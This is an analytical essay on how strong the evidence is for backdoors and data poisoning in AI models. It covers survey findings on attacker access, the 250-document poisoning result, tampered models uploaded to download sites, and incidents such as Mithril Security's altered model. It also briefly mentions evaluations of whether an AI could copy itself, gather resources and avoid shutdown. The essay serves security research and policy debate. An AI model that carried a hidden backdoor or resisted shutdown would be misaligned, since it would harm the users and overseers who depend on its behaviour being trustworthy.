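Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can change the training data or the weights. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues checked whether such assumptions match real systems. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could see or change, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of academic attack.

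All six attacks were possible against some of the systems, but the researchers concluded that academic work was often "too generous" to the attacker. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Among the respondents, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said it was open to anyone. An attacker following the usual academic plan must reach the training data to plant a backdoor and send inputs to the finished model to trigger it. Only 4.7% of respondents let outsiders do both.

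The same survey also found that 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from somebody else, which an attacker could have tampered with. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, about 17% had taken more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could have changed it before the company collected it. Someone who read only the earlier figures could reasonably conclude that few systems were exposed.

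The 2025 result also weakens part of the criticism. If a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, it matters less that academics assumed attackers controlled 10% to 30% of the data. The objection about access still holds, because an outsider would find it hard to get even 250 documents into the training data of a company that uses only its own records.

The survey has other limits. Respondents could report only the access they knew about, so the real threat may be greater, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. Most respondents worked for European or North American companies, and 70 of the 271 did not finish the questionnaire. Many of the systems used far simpler data than a language model does. The 4.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many of today's chatbots and coding agents are exposed.

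Data access doesn't matter in the two Microsoft studies, because an attacker who publishes a tampered model only has to persuade people to download it. Zeng and colleagues also warn about employees who can alter a model before their company releases it. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. The company said the intern had disrupted a research project, but it did not mention a hidden trigger.

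### Real cases by late 2026

Documented real-world cases should move experts most, but they are also the scarcest evidence. In August 2026, Viola Zhou reported in Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, even though American officials cited backdoors as grounds for restricting such models. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarises the report. Albergotti had reached much the same conclusion in July. In November, Pogorelec reported that Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus.

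Zhou's finding is limited to major Chinese models and public evidence, so it does not cover altered copies that strangers upload to download sites or anything a government has found and kept secret.

Several real incidents have some of the features of a backdoor. One began as a demonstration in 2023, when the company Mithril Security altered an open-weight model to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The altered model still performed normally on standard tests. The table compares this incident with others.

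| Incident | Who caused it | Did the model learn or store the behaviour? | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal | Outsiders with bad intentions | Yes | None described |
| Tampering with the LiteLLM library | Criminals | No, it was ordinary malicious code | None in a model |
| Mithril Security's altered model | Researchers giving a demonstration | Yes | Only a question on the chosen subject |
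| Interference with training at ByteDance | An intern, according to the company | Unclear | None described |
| Claude Code's hidden marker | Anthropic | No, it was in the program around the model | Yes, a custom address |
| Qwen's upload attempt | Unknown, possibly nobody | Apparently | None found |

A confirmed malicious backdoor would combine an attacker, behaviour in the model itself and a hidden trigger, and none of these incidents has all three.

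### What the lack of cases is worth

The lack of confirmed cases is reassuring only to the extent that people would have noticed one. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that security researchers had not agreed on a practical defence that would work at scale. Syros and colleagues add that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is clean.

Even when detection is weak, a lack of public cases is fairly good evidence against large numbers of backdoors, though very weak evidence against a few. Suppose each backdoor in a widely used model had a 5% chance of having become public by now. If attackers had planted three, there would be an 86% chance that none had become public. If they had planted 100, that chance would be less than 1%.

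This calculation assumes that each backdoor's chance of discovery is independent of the others. If all 100 attackers used a method that no existing tool can detect, all the backdoors might stay hidden. The 5% is also a guess. If the chance were 0.5% for each backdoor, there would be a 61% chance of hearing about none of them.

Banerjee, who writes about AI policy, suggests that the most successful sabotage never becomes public, because victims are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. This is a good argument for giving little weight to the absence of reported cases. But that absence is not evidence of an attack, because we would expect no more reports if backdoors didn't exist than if they did. It should therefore lower an expert's estimate of how likely backdoors are, or leave it unchanged.

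A systematic search would make the lack of reported backdoors more informative. If a research group picked 1,000 modified models at random from a download site, compared each with its original using a method that catches 90% of Lazarus-style alterations, and found none, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 300 of the site's modified models were altered this way. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". That is true of any one model, but a group could show that this type of backdoor is rare without proving that every model is safe.

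Such a search would not reveal backdoors already present in the original model, because the group would have no clean version to compare it with. A developer that had planted a backdoor would be unlikely to supply one.

### Have experts changed their minds?

People who cite these results are easier to find than people who say the results changed their minds. Anthropic said the 250-document finding challenged an "existing assumption", and Nolan (2025), a journalist at Fortune, wrote that it "undermined some conventional wisdom". The assumption was real, since researchers had designed their experiments around percentages. But neither statement shows how many experts held it firmly or how many gave it up.

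Citations are also weak evidence that research changed an expert's mind. Microsoft cited Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments to explain why backdoors are hard to remove. In *Diane Staheli Testimony*, Staheli (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that data poisoning was "particularly concerning" because developers often train models on unchecked text from the internet. Both Microsoft and Staheli may have held these views already.

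In an April 2026 essay, Fedasiuk cited the 250-document result when calling for stronger checks on sites that distribute models, but he opposed an outright ban on Chinese models as unenforceable. According to Shopifreaks, he told Rest of World in August that retraining and labelling could deal with the risk without a ban, so his public position on bans apparently stayed the same.

Changes in official guidance are easier to trace. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and several partner agencies published advice on protecting the data used in AI. It described poisoning methods that Carlini and colleagues had identified two years earlier, and recommended checksums so developers could tell whether data had changed since someone listed it. Microsoft's threat intelligence staff responded to Lazarus by advising companies to compare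 every version of a model with its declared original before using it and after each update.

This advice shows that the research reached people who write guidance and that they thought it worth acting on, but not that they had previously considered the danger small. Microsoft was also responding to its own research, so its advice is weak evidence of how outside experts judged the result.

NIST's reversal on Dual EC is a clearer example of a changed position. It came only after NSA documents were leaked, which fits the view that evidence of what someone did carries more weight than proof that a backdoor is possible. However, the leak also put NIST under great public pressure, and an agency can change its advice without its staff changing their minds.

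### Studies of people updating

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies predictions, tested whether argument and shared evidence bring opposing experts together. In its project, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent weeks reading and debating. One group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

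The participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even so, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

This study concerned extinction. People may agree more easily about a particular attack on software, because a developer can test whether a backdoor survives training, but nobody can run an experiment to test a forecast about extinction this century. The study's method is still useful for backdoors. If experts say in advance which results would change their estimates, and by how much, they can't easily decide afterwards that they had expected a result all along.

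Telling officials about research can change what they do. In an experiment published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some Brazilian mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters than towns whose mayors weren't told. The mayors had a cheap and simple way to act on the finding, which many backdoor warnings don't offer.

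In experiments by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, policymakers and researchers responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If AI experts behave the same way, they may remember that 250 documents were enough to backdoor a model and forget that the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

Changing experts' opinions may not change practice. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders significantly less access to their data or models. The researchers suggest that business needs may explain access better than knowledge does. For example, a company that sells predictions to the public has to accept inputs from the public, however much its engineers know about security.

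None of the statements and guidance about backdoors described above includes data on what experts believed before and after a result. Grosse and colleagues surveyed their respondents only once, so their survey can't provide this either. A laboratory about to publish a major result could have an outside polling group ask several hundred experts for their estimates, show the result to a random half before publication, and then ask everyone again.

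The questions would need to cover each claim in a backdoor warning separately. The 250-document result, for example, is evidence only about how easily an outsider could poison a model. If experts also raised their estimates of motive and of actual attacks after seeing it, they would probably be responding more to general alarm than to the experiment's finding.
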